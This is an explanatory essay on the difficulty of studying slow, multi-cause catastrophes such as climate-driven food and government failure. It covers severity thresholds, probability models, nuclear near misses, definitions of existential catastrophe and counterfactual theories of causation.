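# Why slow, complex catastrophes are hard to study

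## What is a slow, complex catastrophe, and how does it differ from a sudden one?

A slow, complex catastrophe is a very large harm that accumulates over years to centuries through many interacting causes, with no single event that starts it. Climate change is the most familiar candidate. Others include the loss of farmland and fresh water, the decline of ecosystems, and the gradual failure of trade and government. Several of these may happen together. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that researchers studying threats to humanity as a whole have typically dealt instead with discrete "knock out" events, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics, and with their direct consequences.

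Suppose astronomers find an asteroid several kilometres across on a collision course with Earth. They can calculate the day of the impact from its orbit. The event is easy to describe, since a rock of known size and speed hits the ground, and nobody would argue afterwards about the cause. For asteroids that nobody has found yet, astronomers can use sky surveys and the ages of old craters to estimate roughly how many impacts occur per million years.

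Suppose instead that the world warms by three degrees over eighty years. Harvests fail more often. Exporting countries hold back grain for their own people, which pushes prices up further, as such restrictions usually do according to *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025). Several governments fall, wars and mass migration follow, and hundreds of millions of people die who would otherwise have lived. It is hard to say when this catastrophe happened, since a historian could date its start to the first export ban, the first fallen government, or the coal furnaces of the nineteenth century. It is also unclear what to call it, because it was a famine, a series of wars and a climate disaster at once. There was no record of how often such catastrophes happen, because nothing like it had happened before on that scale. The cause is hard to single out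 too, because the warming, the export bans and the weak governments might each have done limited damage without the others.

Knowing an asteroid's orbit does little to help estimate how many people would die in the years after an impact. Seth Baum (2026) describes asteroid collision as the best understood global catastrophic risk, but still a highly uncertain one. Baum is a risk analyst and the co-founder and executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research organisation. Baum's work is relevant to slow catastrophes because it covers how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, what uncertainty about severity implies, how to estimate probabilities without past cases, and how one catastrophe can set off another.

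### How much harm counts

Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the possibility of harm to humanity above some stated global threshold of severity. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) lists several definitions with different thresholds. In 1992, the astronomer David Morrison proposed the death of 25% of humanity, or about two billion people today. The US National Research Council used one billion deaths in 2010, and Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used 10% of humanity in 2016, or about 800 million people today. Other definitions give no number and refer to serious damage to civilisation or to the breakdown of the systems that keep people alive.

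Such thresholds suit sudden events, where one can count the dead, but are harder to apply over decades. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so deaths equal to a quarter of today's population will occur within about 35 years even without a catastrophe. A threshold in deaths therefore works for a slow process only if it counts deaths above the number that would have occurred anyway, and that number has to be estimated. A threshold in population size has a different flaw, since a population can shrink by a quarter through low birth rates without anyone dying early. Luke Kemp and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2022 with a definition that requires the loss of 25% of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a stated period of years or decades. The choice of period matters a great deal, because a process that takes 150 years to do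 its damage may never meet the threshold within any one generation.

An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is the possibility of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. Most later writers start from this definition. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish existential catastrophes from other global catastrophes mainly by whether humanity recovers. A century of famine that killed three billion people would be a global catastrophe by every threshold above, but it would not be existential if the survivors' descendants rebuilt what was lost.

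### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Disaster researchers usually divide risk into parts instead of treating an earthquake or a drought as a risk in itself. Nathaniel Cooke's introduction to the field illustrates these parts with an earthquake that strikes a village. The earthquake is the hazard, the potentially harmful phenomenon. Exposure is the presence of people and things where the hazard can reach them, and the village is exposed because it stands in an earthquake zone. Vulnerability is their tendency to suffer harm when the hazard reaches them, and the village is vulnerable because it has badly constructed buildings and no warning system. The villagers also have capacities, such as tools, skills and experience of earlier disasters. The response is whatever people do just before, during or just after the event. In the village it is a relief operation, though a response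 can also make matters worse.

The same earthquake under an empty desert harms nobody. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three legal scholars, express this as a product in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024), a chapter that first appeared as a journal article in 2018:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Because the factors are multiplied, there is no risk if any of them is zero, and a modest hazard can do enormous damage where the other factors are large. Cooke warns against putting numbers into such formulas, because their parts overlap and they only illustrate what risk consists of.

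Hazard and vulnerability overlap most in slow processes. Soil loss is a hazard to a farming country because it lowers harvests year after year, and a vulnerability because thin soil makes crops fail in an ordinary drought. Climate change is also both. Arnscheidt and colleagues list it among the hazards, while Baum suggests it may be more productive to treat it as a factor in other catastrophic risks than as a risk on its own. An analyst can study what an earthquake does to a village by treating the village as fixed, but over eighty years of warming the village changes too, partly because of the warming.

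### Collapse without a spectacular hazard

Liu and colleagues use the formula to criticise how their field looks for dangers. Bostrom defined existential risk by its outcome and did not specify the route. In practice, they argue, researchers looked for single events that could produce the outcome directly and within a short time. Such an event is sufficient for extinction or permanent collapse, but it is not necessary. A society with severe enough weaknesses could reach the same end through a series of minor shocks, or through the interaction of trends that nobody would list as a catastrophic risk. Liu and colleagues call these slower routes "boring apocalypses". Blocking the spectacular hazards one at a time might therefore do little to reduce the overall probability of extinction or permanent collapse.

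They sort the weaknesses by origin to make them easier to find. Some come with being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food, water and air. Others exist because people have failed to build a defence, such as an adequate warning system for supervolcanoes. Others are by-products of what people do. Farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops because those crops are profitable, so a single crop disease could do damage everywhere. The last group is deliberate. Some nuclear states keep their missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, accepting a higher chance of accidental war for the sake of deterrence.

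Some evidence from history and palaeontology suggests that sudden shocks can be catastrophic because a system is already fragile. Liu and colleagues cite historical studies in which small external shocks brought down fragile societies. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that researchers who study collapse broadly agree that a particular hazard may start it, but feedbacks within the system then carry it through. According to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, research on mass extinctions suggests that ecological communities had already lost resilience before asteroid strikes or massive volcanic eruptions could devastate them, so even the standard example of a sudden catastrophe may have had a slow part.

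The idea has also spread beyond its first advocates. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a briefing note on the causes of global and existential catastrophe, examines which hazards become catastrophic when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

Liu and colleagues suggest that boring apocalypses may be the more common and more troublesome kind, but their argument shows only that such routes are possible, not how often they occur. The historical record doesn't give a frequency either, because the collapses in it were regional and humanity survived them all. Liu and colleagues also grant an exception for hazards so large that no resilience would help, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

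A telescope can find an asteroid before it arrives, but a vulnerability may stay hidden until something tests it. Almost any defect of a modern society could also count as a vulnerability, from distrust of officials to flaws in computer chips. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh welcome the wider view but concede that it may be hard to set strict bounds on the field once it includes slow and cascading dangers.

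### Four properties that come apart

Unlike an asteroid impact, the eighty-year failure of food, trade and government is slow, has many causes, lacks a trigger, and has no precedent. A trigger is a short, datable event that sets off a larger change in a system already under stress. Discussions of slow catastrophe often treat these four features as one, although each creates a different problem and can occur without the others.

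| Case | Time over which harm builds | Causes | Trigger | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Seconds to years | One dominant cause | The impact | In the geological record |
| Pandemic | Months to years | Many | The first human infections | Several |
| Nuclear winter | Weeks to years | War, then smoke and crop failure | The first nuclear strikes | None |
| Brightening of the Sun | Hundreds of millions of years or more | One | None | None on Earth |
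| Failure of food, trade and government under warming | Decades | Many | None | None on this scale |

Slowness alone does not make a catastrophe very hard to study. The Sun is growing hotter and larger and, as Baum notes, will make Earth uninhabitable in hundreds of millions to billions of years. Although this has never happened to Earth before, astronomers can describe it with some confidence because it has one well-understood cause and they can observe other stars at later stages of life.

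"Slow" can also describe either the build-up to a catastrophe or the harm itself. The International Risk Governance Council held a workshop on "slow-developing catastrophic risks" in 2011. The council's *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* describes processes that are hardly noticeable at first and may end in a sudden shift from one state to another. The build-up in such cases is slow, but the harm may be fast. In other cases the harm itself arrives gradually, with no dramatic end. Slowness could make a catastrophe more or less dangerous. Baum points out that people may find gradual change easier to adapt to but may also feel less pressure to adapt. The effects of climate change last for centuries or longer, whereas normal conditions return fairly quickly after a nuclear winter.

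A catastrophe can have many causes and still happen quickly. COVID-19 crossed the world in months, and Arnscheidt and colleagues use it to show how a system can amplify a hazard, because transport networks spread the virus and economic and social disruption added to the damage. They also distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. An engineer can work out the behaviour of a jet engine, which is complicated, from its parts, but the interactions in a complex system produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts alone. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

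The same hazard can cause a simple catastrophe at one level of severity and a complex one at another. Baum gives the example of global warming. Warming of 20°C would cause a catastrophe directly by pushing temperatures in much of the world past what the human body can stand, though some people might survive in cooler places. Moderate warming could do comparable harm only through a longer chain of food shortages, violent conflict and disease. Nuclear winter is another example. A war with thousands of explosions could bring winter temperatures in summer, while a war with a few dozen would leave most people alive at first, and the outcome would depend on how societies coped. The more moderate scenarios may also be more probable.

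Speed also does not determine whether a catastrophe has a clear trigger. A traffic jam can form within minutes on a crowded motorway without a crash or breakdown. The damage European rabbits did to Australian land built up over decades, but it followed a datable event, their release in Victoria in 1859. Cooke writes that abrupt and even catastrophic changes can arise purely from a system's internal behaviour.

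Lack of precedent alone can make a catastrophe hard to study. Nuclear winter would be fast and have an unmistakable trigger, but nobody has ever observed one, so researchers have to rely on models. According to Baum, the first influential study, in 1983, found cooling of up to 35°C in the middle latitudes. Improved three-dimensional models later put the figure at about 10°C, a large change for a hazard governed mostly by physics.

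A slow, complex catastrophe combines all four properties, and they compound one another. Physics could substitute for precedent in the case of the Sun because there was only one cause to model. A pandemic has many interacting causes, but earlier outbreaks offer some guidance. Analysts studying the failure of food, trade and government under warming have neither a precedent nor a single cause to model.

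### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

The best-known attempt to classify risks this way is the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann's *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2018). She divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones, and says people neglect the unsexy ones. Cooke summarises the division as three contrasts.

The first distinction is between epistemic neatness and messiness, or how well a risk fits into existing disciplines. Asteroids belong to astronomy, pandemics to epidemiology and medicine, and a hostile takeover by artificial intelligence to computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. Unsexy risks cut across disciplines without clearly belonging to any, which makes them hard to study, explain and fund.

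The second difference is speed of onset. Sexy risks take shape within hours or at most a few years, while unsexy ones build up gradually, often as hidden damage to shared goods, as people adjust their idea of what is normal. Kuhlemann (2018), in an essay for *The Ecological Citizen*, compares the situation to living off a bank account that holds a large deposit of unknown size. Someone who withdraws more than the interest each year may have no trouble for a long time and may come to believe the money will never run out. But the withdrawals are unsustainable, and each year they leave less room for an unexpected expense or a wrong guess about the balance.

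Third, sexy risks have an advanced technology as their cause, their only solution, or both. Unsexy risks come mainly from ordinary human behaviour and attitudes, and reducing them may require far-reaching social change.

The first two contrasts correspond fairly well to multiplicity of causes and slowness. The third is less sound, because climate change depends on engines and power stations as much as on habits, and a nuclear war would begin with human decisions. The typology also leaves out precedent. Asteroid impacts and AI takeover both count as sexy, although geologists can study craters from past impacts and there is no past AI takeover to study. The typology is therefore a better guide to how people react to risks than to how much anyone can know about them.

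Kuhlemann's main example of an unsexy risk is human overpopulation, but Cooke reports that the vast majority of GCR scholars do not take it seriously as one. Newer forecasts also put the population peak lower and earlier than Kuhlemann expected. In her *Ecological Citizen* essay, she expected eleven billion people towards the end of this century and further growth well into the next. The United Nations now forecasts a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s (Kurier, *Weltbevölkerung*, 2026). A model published in August 2026 by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague puts the peak at nine billion in 2056, followed by decline, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (*新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026).

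An earlier peak does not refute Kuhlemann's argument, which concerns the size of the population more than its growth. She held that seven billion people were already too many for the resources they depend on, and the new model still projects nine billion at the peak. Her claim that population is the underlying risk is harder to defend. She accepts the common formula in which environmental impact equals population times affluence times technology, and argues that a smaller population always means a smaller impact if the other two are fixed. That is true, but lower affluence also means a smaller impact if population and technology are fixed, so the formula gives no reason to single out population.

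## Can a catastrophe be given a probability if it has no clear beginning?

Risk analysts usually treat a catastrophe as an event that either happens in a given year or does not. If p is the probability that it happens in any one year, the chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one event in T years is therefore:

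1 − (1 − p)^T

The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. It used this figure to decide how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future, when there may be nobody left to enjoy them. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100).

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) uses a version of the formula that starts from a rate, the average number of events per year. If the rate is λ, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.1 per year, the chance is 9.5% in a year, 63% in a decade and almost 100% in a century. For rare events, the rate and the yearly probability are nearly equal, so both formulas give 9.5% per century under the Stern Review's assumption.

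To use either formula, an analyst has to count the events, date each one, and separate the harm it causes from harm with other causes. The simple versions also assume that the probability stays the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. A changing probability is easy to handle. If it rose steadily from zero to 0.2% over a century, the probability for the whole century would still be about 9.5%, because the yearly average would still be 0.1%. Dependence between years is harder to handle for slow processes such as soil loss, because a country starts each year with whatever soil the last one left.

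### How probability depends on severity

An event's probability is only half of what an analyst needs, because most wars and most pandemics fall far short of a global catastrophe. Baum took up this point in 2020, in a reply to a survey by SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Baum split the probability of an existential catastrophe from a given source into two factors:

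P(EC) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the initial event happens, such as the outbreak of a nuclear war. P2 is the probability that the event, once it has happened, does enough harm to cross the severity threshold. Baum followed Beard and colleagues in setting that threshold at the collapse of civilisation, which is lower than Bostrom's. To find P2, an analyst draws up a probability distribution for the severity S of the event and takes the part of it that lies at or above the threshold S_T:

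P2 = P(S ≥ S_T)

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%. Suppose also that such a war has a 50% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity and a 20% chance of killing at least a quarter. The probability of a global catastrophe from nuclear war is then 5% by Cotton-Barratt's threshold and 2% by Morrison's, with no disagreement at all about the war. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

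The two factors call for different kinds of expertise. P1 falls under conventional risk analysis, which has long dealt with the failure of reactors and dams. P2 depends largely on how well the survivors cope, which few people study. Nobody knows how many deaths or failed states would make a collapse irreversible, so P2 can depend on two unknowns: how severe the event is, and how severe it must be to cause irreversible collapse.

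The split works well for an asteroid, where the impact is plainly the initial event, but it is much less useful for climate change. If the initial event is "the climate warms", it has already happened, so P1 is 1 and only P2 is left to estimate. An analyst could instead give a probability to a later event, such as three degrees of warming, but three degrees is an arbitrary round number, and nothing in particular has to happen when the world reaches it.

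Baum discusses two complications in the relation between probability and severity. Catastrophes happen at different speeds, and several can happen at once.

### A quarter of humanity in a year or in a century

If a pandemic killed 25% of humanity in a single year, the catastrophe would have a clear date. Suppose instead that the population fell by 25% over a century at a steady rate. The yearly fall r would satisfy (1 − r)^100 = 0.75, so it would be about 0.29%. Japan's population has been shrinking faster than that in recent years, mainly because of low birth rates, and demographers treat this as an ordinary if unwelcome decline.

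How large the loss looks depends on how long the analyst watches:

| Period of measurement | Fall in population |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.29% |
| 10 years | 2.8% |
| 50 years | 13.4% |
| 100 years | 25% |

An analyst who works year by year will never find a year in which the loss comes near the threshold. P2 is then zero for every year, so adding it up over a hundred years also gives zero. Over fifty years, however, the same decline is a global catastrophe by the 10% threshold but not by the 25% one, and over a hundred years it is a catastrophe by both.

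A long period can hide a fast catastrophe, so always using one does not solve the problem. If a quarter of humanity died suddenly, growth of 1% a year would restore the old population in about 29 years. Someone who compared only the population in the first and last years of a century might see no loss.

A rise in deaths is harder to overlook than a fall in total population. In a world of eight billion, a 0.29% decline is about 23 million people in the first year. If births balanced the usual 60 million deaths and the whole decline came from additional deaths, the yearly toll would rise to about 83 million, which statisticians would certainly notice. The decline would be harder to detect if part of it came from fewer births and the additional deaths rose gradually and were recorded under many different causes.

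### Two harms that each stay below the threshold

Suppose two harms would each kill 15% of humanity. Neither alone reaches a 25% threshold for a global catastrophe. If both happen, and the second kills 15% of those who survived the first, about 72% of the original population is left (0.85 × 0.85). About 28% have died, so together the two harms are a global catastrophe.

The total would be closer to 15% if both harms killed the same frail or poor people, and 30% if they killed entirely different people. It could be even higher if the first harm left the survivors weaker. Harms can also partly cancel. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the example of a nuclear winter that arrives during a period of intense global warming and leaves the average temperature more moderate than either would alone.

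Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of happening this century, and only both together would kill a quarter of humanity. A specialist in either one will correctly report that it has no chance of doing so on its own. Adding the two estimates gives zero, because neither covers the case where both harms happen. That case has a 1% chance if the harms are independent, and a 5% chance if one follows the other half the time. Adding estimates can also overstate the risk. If a climate researcher and a nuclear analyst each include wars that start over failed harvests, the sum counts those wars twice.

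Slow harms are also much more likely to coincide than fast ones. Two harms that each last a year, at random times in the same century, have only about a 2% chance of overlapping. If each lasts forty years, the chance is about 89%, and if each lasts more than fifty, they must overlap. An analyst should therefore expect slow harms to overlap, and estimating each one separately is least reliable for the harms that last longest.

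### The double catastrophe

*Double Catastrophe* examines a case of this kind involving stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, the temperature would climb rapidly towards the level it would have reached without them. In computer simulations, the temperature rises by around 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when Baum and colleagues wrote the paper.

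Stopping the injections would have such bad consequences that a functioning society would have every reason to continue them. Baum and colleagues suggest that another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, could take away its ability to do so. How large that catastrophe would have to be depends on who runs the programme. If a single country does, a local collapse would be enough, but other countries could resume the injections and then phase them out slowly. A broad international coalition would be far harder to disable. They judge that even the First World War together with the 1918 influenza would have been too small, since major industrial countries such as the United States kept most of their technological capacity.

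A collapse large enough to stop such a coalition would probably kill a large part of humanity, and the rapid warming would then hit the survivors. Baum and colleagues think that isolated farming communities could probably feed themselves by manual labour after a pandemic, as people did for most of history. But with the temperature rising by several degrees per decade, those farmers might no longer know what to plant, and they would probably have lost the science needed to work it out. They might also lack the right seeds. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out extinction, but they think the survivors might adapt and rebuild.

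Whether geoengineering is riskier than leaving the climate to warm depends largely on collapses that humanity would normally recover from, but that would permanently destroy advanced civilisation if they interrupted geoengineering. If a pandemic caused such a collapse, a pandemic expert would not list it as civilisation-ending and a climate scientist would not count it as a climate disaster, so the risk is identified only when someone studies pandemics and climate together.

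Baum and colleagues describe a scenario as a claim about what could plausibly happen, so theirs shows that such combinations are possible, not that this one is likely. Their calculation treats a collapse as equally likely with and without geoengineering, although they acknowledge that a cooler and more prosperous world might be less prone to one. Researchers have debated how serious and manageable the rapid warming would be, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*. In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Baum accepts that climate models can simulate the temperatures but leaves open how people would respond, since nothing like this has happened before.

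It is also a fairly convenient case, because the collapse and the last injection both have dates. The slow part is the build-up of greenhouse gases behind the screen of particles. The longer emissions continue, the faster the temperature rises when the screen disappears.

### What would count as a near miss?

Modern global civilisation has never collapsed, so there are no past cases to count. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists what analysts can use instead: near misses, knowledge of the mechanisms involved, signs that a risk is changing, and expert judgement. Near misses have been especially important in Baum's work on nuclear war.

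There has been one nuclear war, which in 2018 gave a frequency of one in 72 years. Baum and colleagues consider that number a poor guide to the future because the Second World War began before anyone had nuclear weapons, and when the United States used them, no other country could retaliate in kind. They therefore collected 60 historical incidents that may have threatened to turn into nuclear war, and described 14 scenarios for how one could start.

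An earlier model, published by the cryptographer Martin Hellman in 2008, shows how to estimate a probability from incidents of this kind. Hellman divided the path to nuclear war through a Cuban-style crisis into steps. From the historical record, he estimated that events capable of starting such a crisis happen at a rate of 0.06 per year, and that a third of them lead to one. There is no record of how often such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that grows into full-scale war, so he tried values between 10% and 50% for each of these steps. Multiplying the estimates gives a rate of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02% and 0.5% per year, or a chance of roughly 2% to 39% over a century.

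That range is wide, and the historical part of it rests on only three possible initiating events. The incidents themselves are also disputed. During the Cuban missile crisis, US forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing. Scholars have similar disagreements about the record as a whole, and Baum and colleagues did not try to score how close each incident came to war. The incidents are also hard to count, because the Cuban crisis alone contained several ways in which a war could have started.

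Even so, everyone knows that the event these incidents came near to was a nuclear attack. Baum and colleagues describe each nuclear state as having an inclination to use its weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold above which it attacks. Analysts are uncertain about both, but crossing the threshold would result in a missile launch. In a near miss, the inclination comes close to the threshold and then falls back.

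A gradual process has no single event, like a launch, that marks its beginning. If a catastrophe is defined as a 25% fall in population, a decline from 24.9% to 25.1% below the former level meets the definition but barely changes daily life. It is also unclear when a gradual process has stopped short of catastrophe. A country that has lost half its topsoil and still feeds its people may have avoided a catastrophe or may be partway through one.

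The best candidate for a near miss is probably a dangerous trend that people stopped. Industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, until governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. The damage was slow and global, and the worst of it never happened. To judge how near the miss was, a researcher has to model decades of ozone loss that never took place and estimate how people would have responded, whereas the submarine case requires filling in only a few minutes and one order.

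Historians could also study short episodes within a slow process. A year in which several major harvests fail and exporters stop selling grain has a beginning and an end, so historians could collect such years much as Baum and colleagues collected nuclear incidents. They would learn how often the food system comes under severe strain. They would learn less about whether each episode leaves the system weaker, because treating the years as comparable cases means ignoring what carries over from one to the next.

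### Must a catastrophe have a decisive moment?

One response is to deny that a process without a decisive moment is a true existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord took this view in 2020. He described a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and did not count a combination of events that is merely bad in total. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes this description and proposes the contrary hypothesis that smaller harms from AI could accumulate until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

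Such a restriction makes sense because, without it, every lasting harm would eventually count as a global catastrophe, and the term would no longer pick out anything unusual. Road crashes, for example, kill about 1.25 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization figure that Baum and colleagues cite. At that rate they would take 640 years to kill a tenth of humanity, but few people would call this a global catastrophe in progress.

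The decisive moment also need not be when most people die. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. They want to date the catastrophe to when the regime became permanent, because most of what was worth having was lost then. For a slow decline, this suggests looking for the moment when recovery became impossible, whatever the death toll at the time.

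The difficulty comes when recovery gradually becomes less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recognise that humanity's potential is a matter of degree. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Under this definition, if the regime left a slight chance of escape and that chance later vanished, humanity would have suffered two existential catastrophes.

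This definition still requires an event. Suppose the expected value of the future falls by 1% a year for two centuries, through many small and mostly unrelated losses. About 87% of it would be gone, but no single event would have destroyed a large fraction of it. The decline would not meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, though it would leave humanity nearly as badly off as one would.

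One definition that the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) avoids this result. Under this definition, a catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value of the future falls by more than a set fraction, α, of what humanity would lose by going extinct immediately. Greaves introduces it to separate a catastrophe from people's discovery of it, but it also suits slow processes because it needs no event between the two dates.

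This version needs a value for α, and Greaves suggests that 90% would be suitable but 50% would also be reasonable. In the steady decline of 1% a year, expected value halves after 69 years but takes about 229 to fall by 90%, so two analysts who agree on every fact could date the completion of the same catastrophe about 160 years apart. Greaves considers this vagueness desirable because the concept itself is vague. The version also relies on the chances that appear in ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war during the Cuban crisis was between one in three and even. Greaves admits that it is hard to say which level of description is right.

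Vagueness is a serious objection to the claim that every existential catastrophe has a decisive moment, but a much weaker one to the claim that slow catastrophes happen. Midnight is dark even though nobody can name the second at which evening becomes night. A defender of Ord could reply that there must be a last moment at which recovery was still possible, even if nobody could identify it. That is probably true of some processes, such as an ice sheet passing a point beyond which it will melt whatever people do. But where the chance of recovery shrinks smoothly towards zero, the last moment may come centuries after most of the loss, and it would be odd to call that moment the catastrophe.

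Tracing a catastrophe's causes back to their start is not enough to identify when the catastrophe began. Greaves describes someone who helps a stranger cross the road and, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, brings about a totalitarian takeover a century later. It would be strange to call that help a catastrophe, even though the takeover would not have happened without it.

### Giving a probability to an outcome

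An analyst can avoid the search for a beginning by asking about the state of the world at a fixed date, for instance how likely it is that by 2126 at least two billion more people will have died early than would have without further warming. That claim will turn out to be true or false, or very nearly so, and the analyst can give it a probability whether or not an identifiable event sets off the deaths. However, this approach does not provide a yearly rate. The probability is not based on a series of similar events, and a figure for one century cannot simply be scaled up to two.

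Someone also has to choose the date, the measure of harm and the threshold, and these choices are not purely scientific. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a reply to Baum, broadly agrees with him but raises concerns about terms such as "existential catastrophe", which can carry a value judgement as well as a description. This is hard to ignore when a decline is slow. If humanity settled over three centuries into a small, poor and stable farming population, two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

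Beard and colleagues also accept Baum's finding that the better methods of estimation take more work, though they think researchers could easily make the methods both more rigorous and easier to use. They add that context affects which kinds of probability claim are appropriate. Baum similarly argues that nobody needs an estimate of the risk from global warming to decide to turn off the light when leaving a room, but a government that has to divide its attention between global catastrophic risks and everything else may well need one. For a rough ranking of risks, it may not matter much that the threshold is arbitrary, provided the analyst uses the same one for every risk.

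The hardest part of the question about 2126 is estimating how many people would have died early without further warming, in a century that also had wars, epidemics and bad governments, some of them partly caused by the warming.

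## How can causes be separated when many act together and none is a trigger?

Causal attribution means saying which causes produced an outcome and how much each contributed. It depends on counterfactual claims about what would have happened if a given cause had been absent, such as an estimate of how many people would have died without further warming. These claims are easy to make about an asteroid, but much harder when several stressors (lasting conditions or trends that weaken a system, such as soil loss or rising debt) have worn a society down for decades.

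Consider a country with two stressors, a long drought and weak institutions. Its courts barely function and its government collects few taxes. Suppose the chance that such a country collapses within thirty years is as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| No drought | 2% | 6% |
| Drought | 4% | 30% |

Now imagine a hundred countries with both stressors. Thirty of them collapse. Without the drought only six would have, with strong institutions only four, and with neither stressor only two. If neither stressor ever protects a country, the simplest breakdown that fits these figures is this:

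| What the collapse needed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Drought and weak institutions together | 22 |
| Weak institutions, but not the drought | 4 |
| The drought, but not weak institutions | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |

In most of these countries, then, it makes little sense to ask which of the two stressors was responsible.

### What would have happened otherwise?

In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) developed a remark of David Hume's into a test. When one event follows another, the second depends causally on the first if the second would not have happened without the first. Applying the test means comparing the actual world with the possible worlds that lack the first event but otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. By this test, the drought was a cause of collapse in 24 of the 30 countries, and weak institutions were in 26.

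Lewis limited his analysis to events, such as battles, conversations and deaths. He accepted that other things can be causes but had no full list of them. In his account, the closest world without an event usually matches real history until just before the event, then departs from it through a small violation of the laws of nature. A historian can remove an assassination this way by supposing that the gun jammed. Weak institutions are harder to remove because they are a condition that lasts for decades. No last-minute change would give a country honest judges and a working tax office. The historian has to go back perhaps fifty years and alter elections, salaries and schools, and almost everything that followed might then be different too.

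It is also unclear what to leave unchanged when imagining that a cause had been different. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, gives the example of imagining Caesar in command in the Korean War. One can keep Caesar's military knowledge or the weapons of that war, and the two choices give different results. Similarly, a poor country would probably have been richer if its institutions had been strong. An analyst who keeps its actual poverty will find a smaller effect of institutions than one who lets its wealth change.

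The test identifies causes but doesn't rank them. Lewis declined to say what makes one of them "the" cause, noting that people may single out the abnormal ones, the ones under human control, or just the ones they want to talk about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a cause as what makes the difference against some background. If a country has had weak institutions for a century, people will treat them as the background and blame the drought. If the country has always been dry but its institutions decayed recently, they will blame the institutions, even though the probabilities could be identical in both cases.

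### Causes that stand in for one another

The counterfactual test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a country collapses, and either drought or weak institutions alone would have brought it down. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the collapse, so by the test neither was a cause, even though the country would have survived with better institutions and no drought. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside because he had no firm opinion about them. He later added that one can still call the combination a cause.

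Overdetermination could easily mislead a researcher who models a society with ten stressors and removes them one at a time. The researcher might find that no single removal prevents the collapse and conclude that none of the ten matters. Statistics may not reveal overdetermination either. The percentages in the example would fit equally well if collapse was overdetermined in two of the thirty countries, 24 needed both stressors, two needed only weak institutions, and two would have collapsed with neither. Even someone who knew all four probabilities exactly could not tell which breakdown was right.

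In other cases, one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Lewis describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this preemption. In a slow collapse, a drought might empty the granaries and bring down a government in 2040. The drought caused the fall, but without it foreign creditors would have bankrupted the government and brought it down in 2042.

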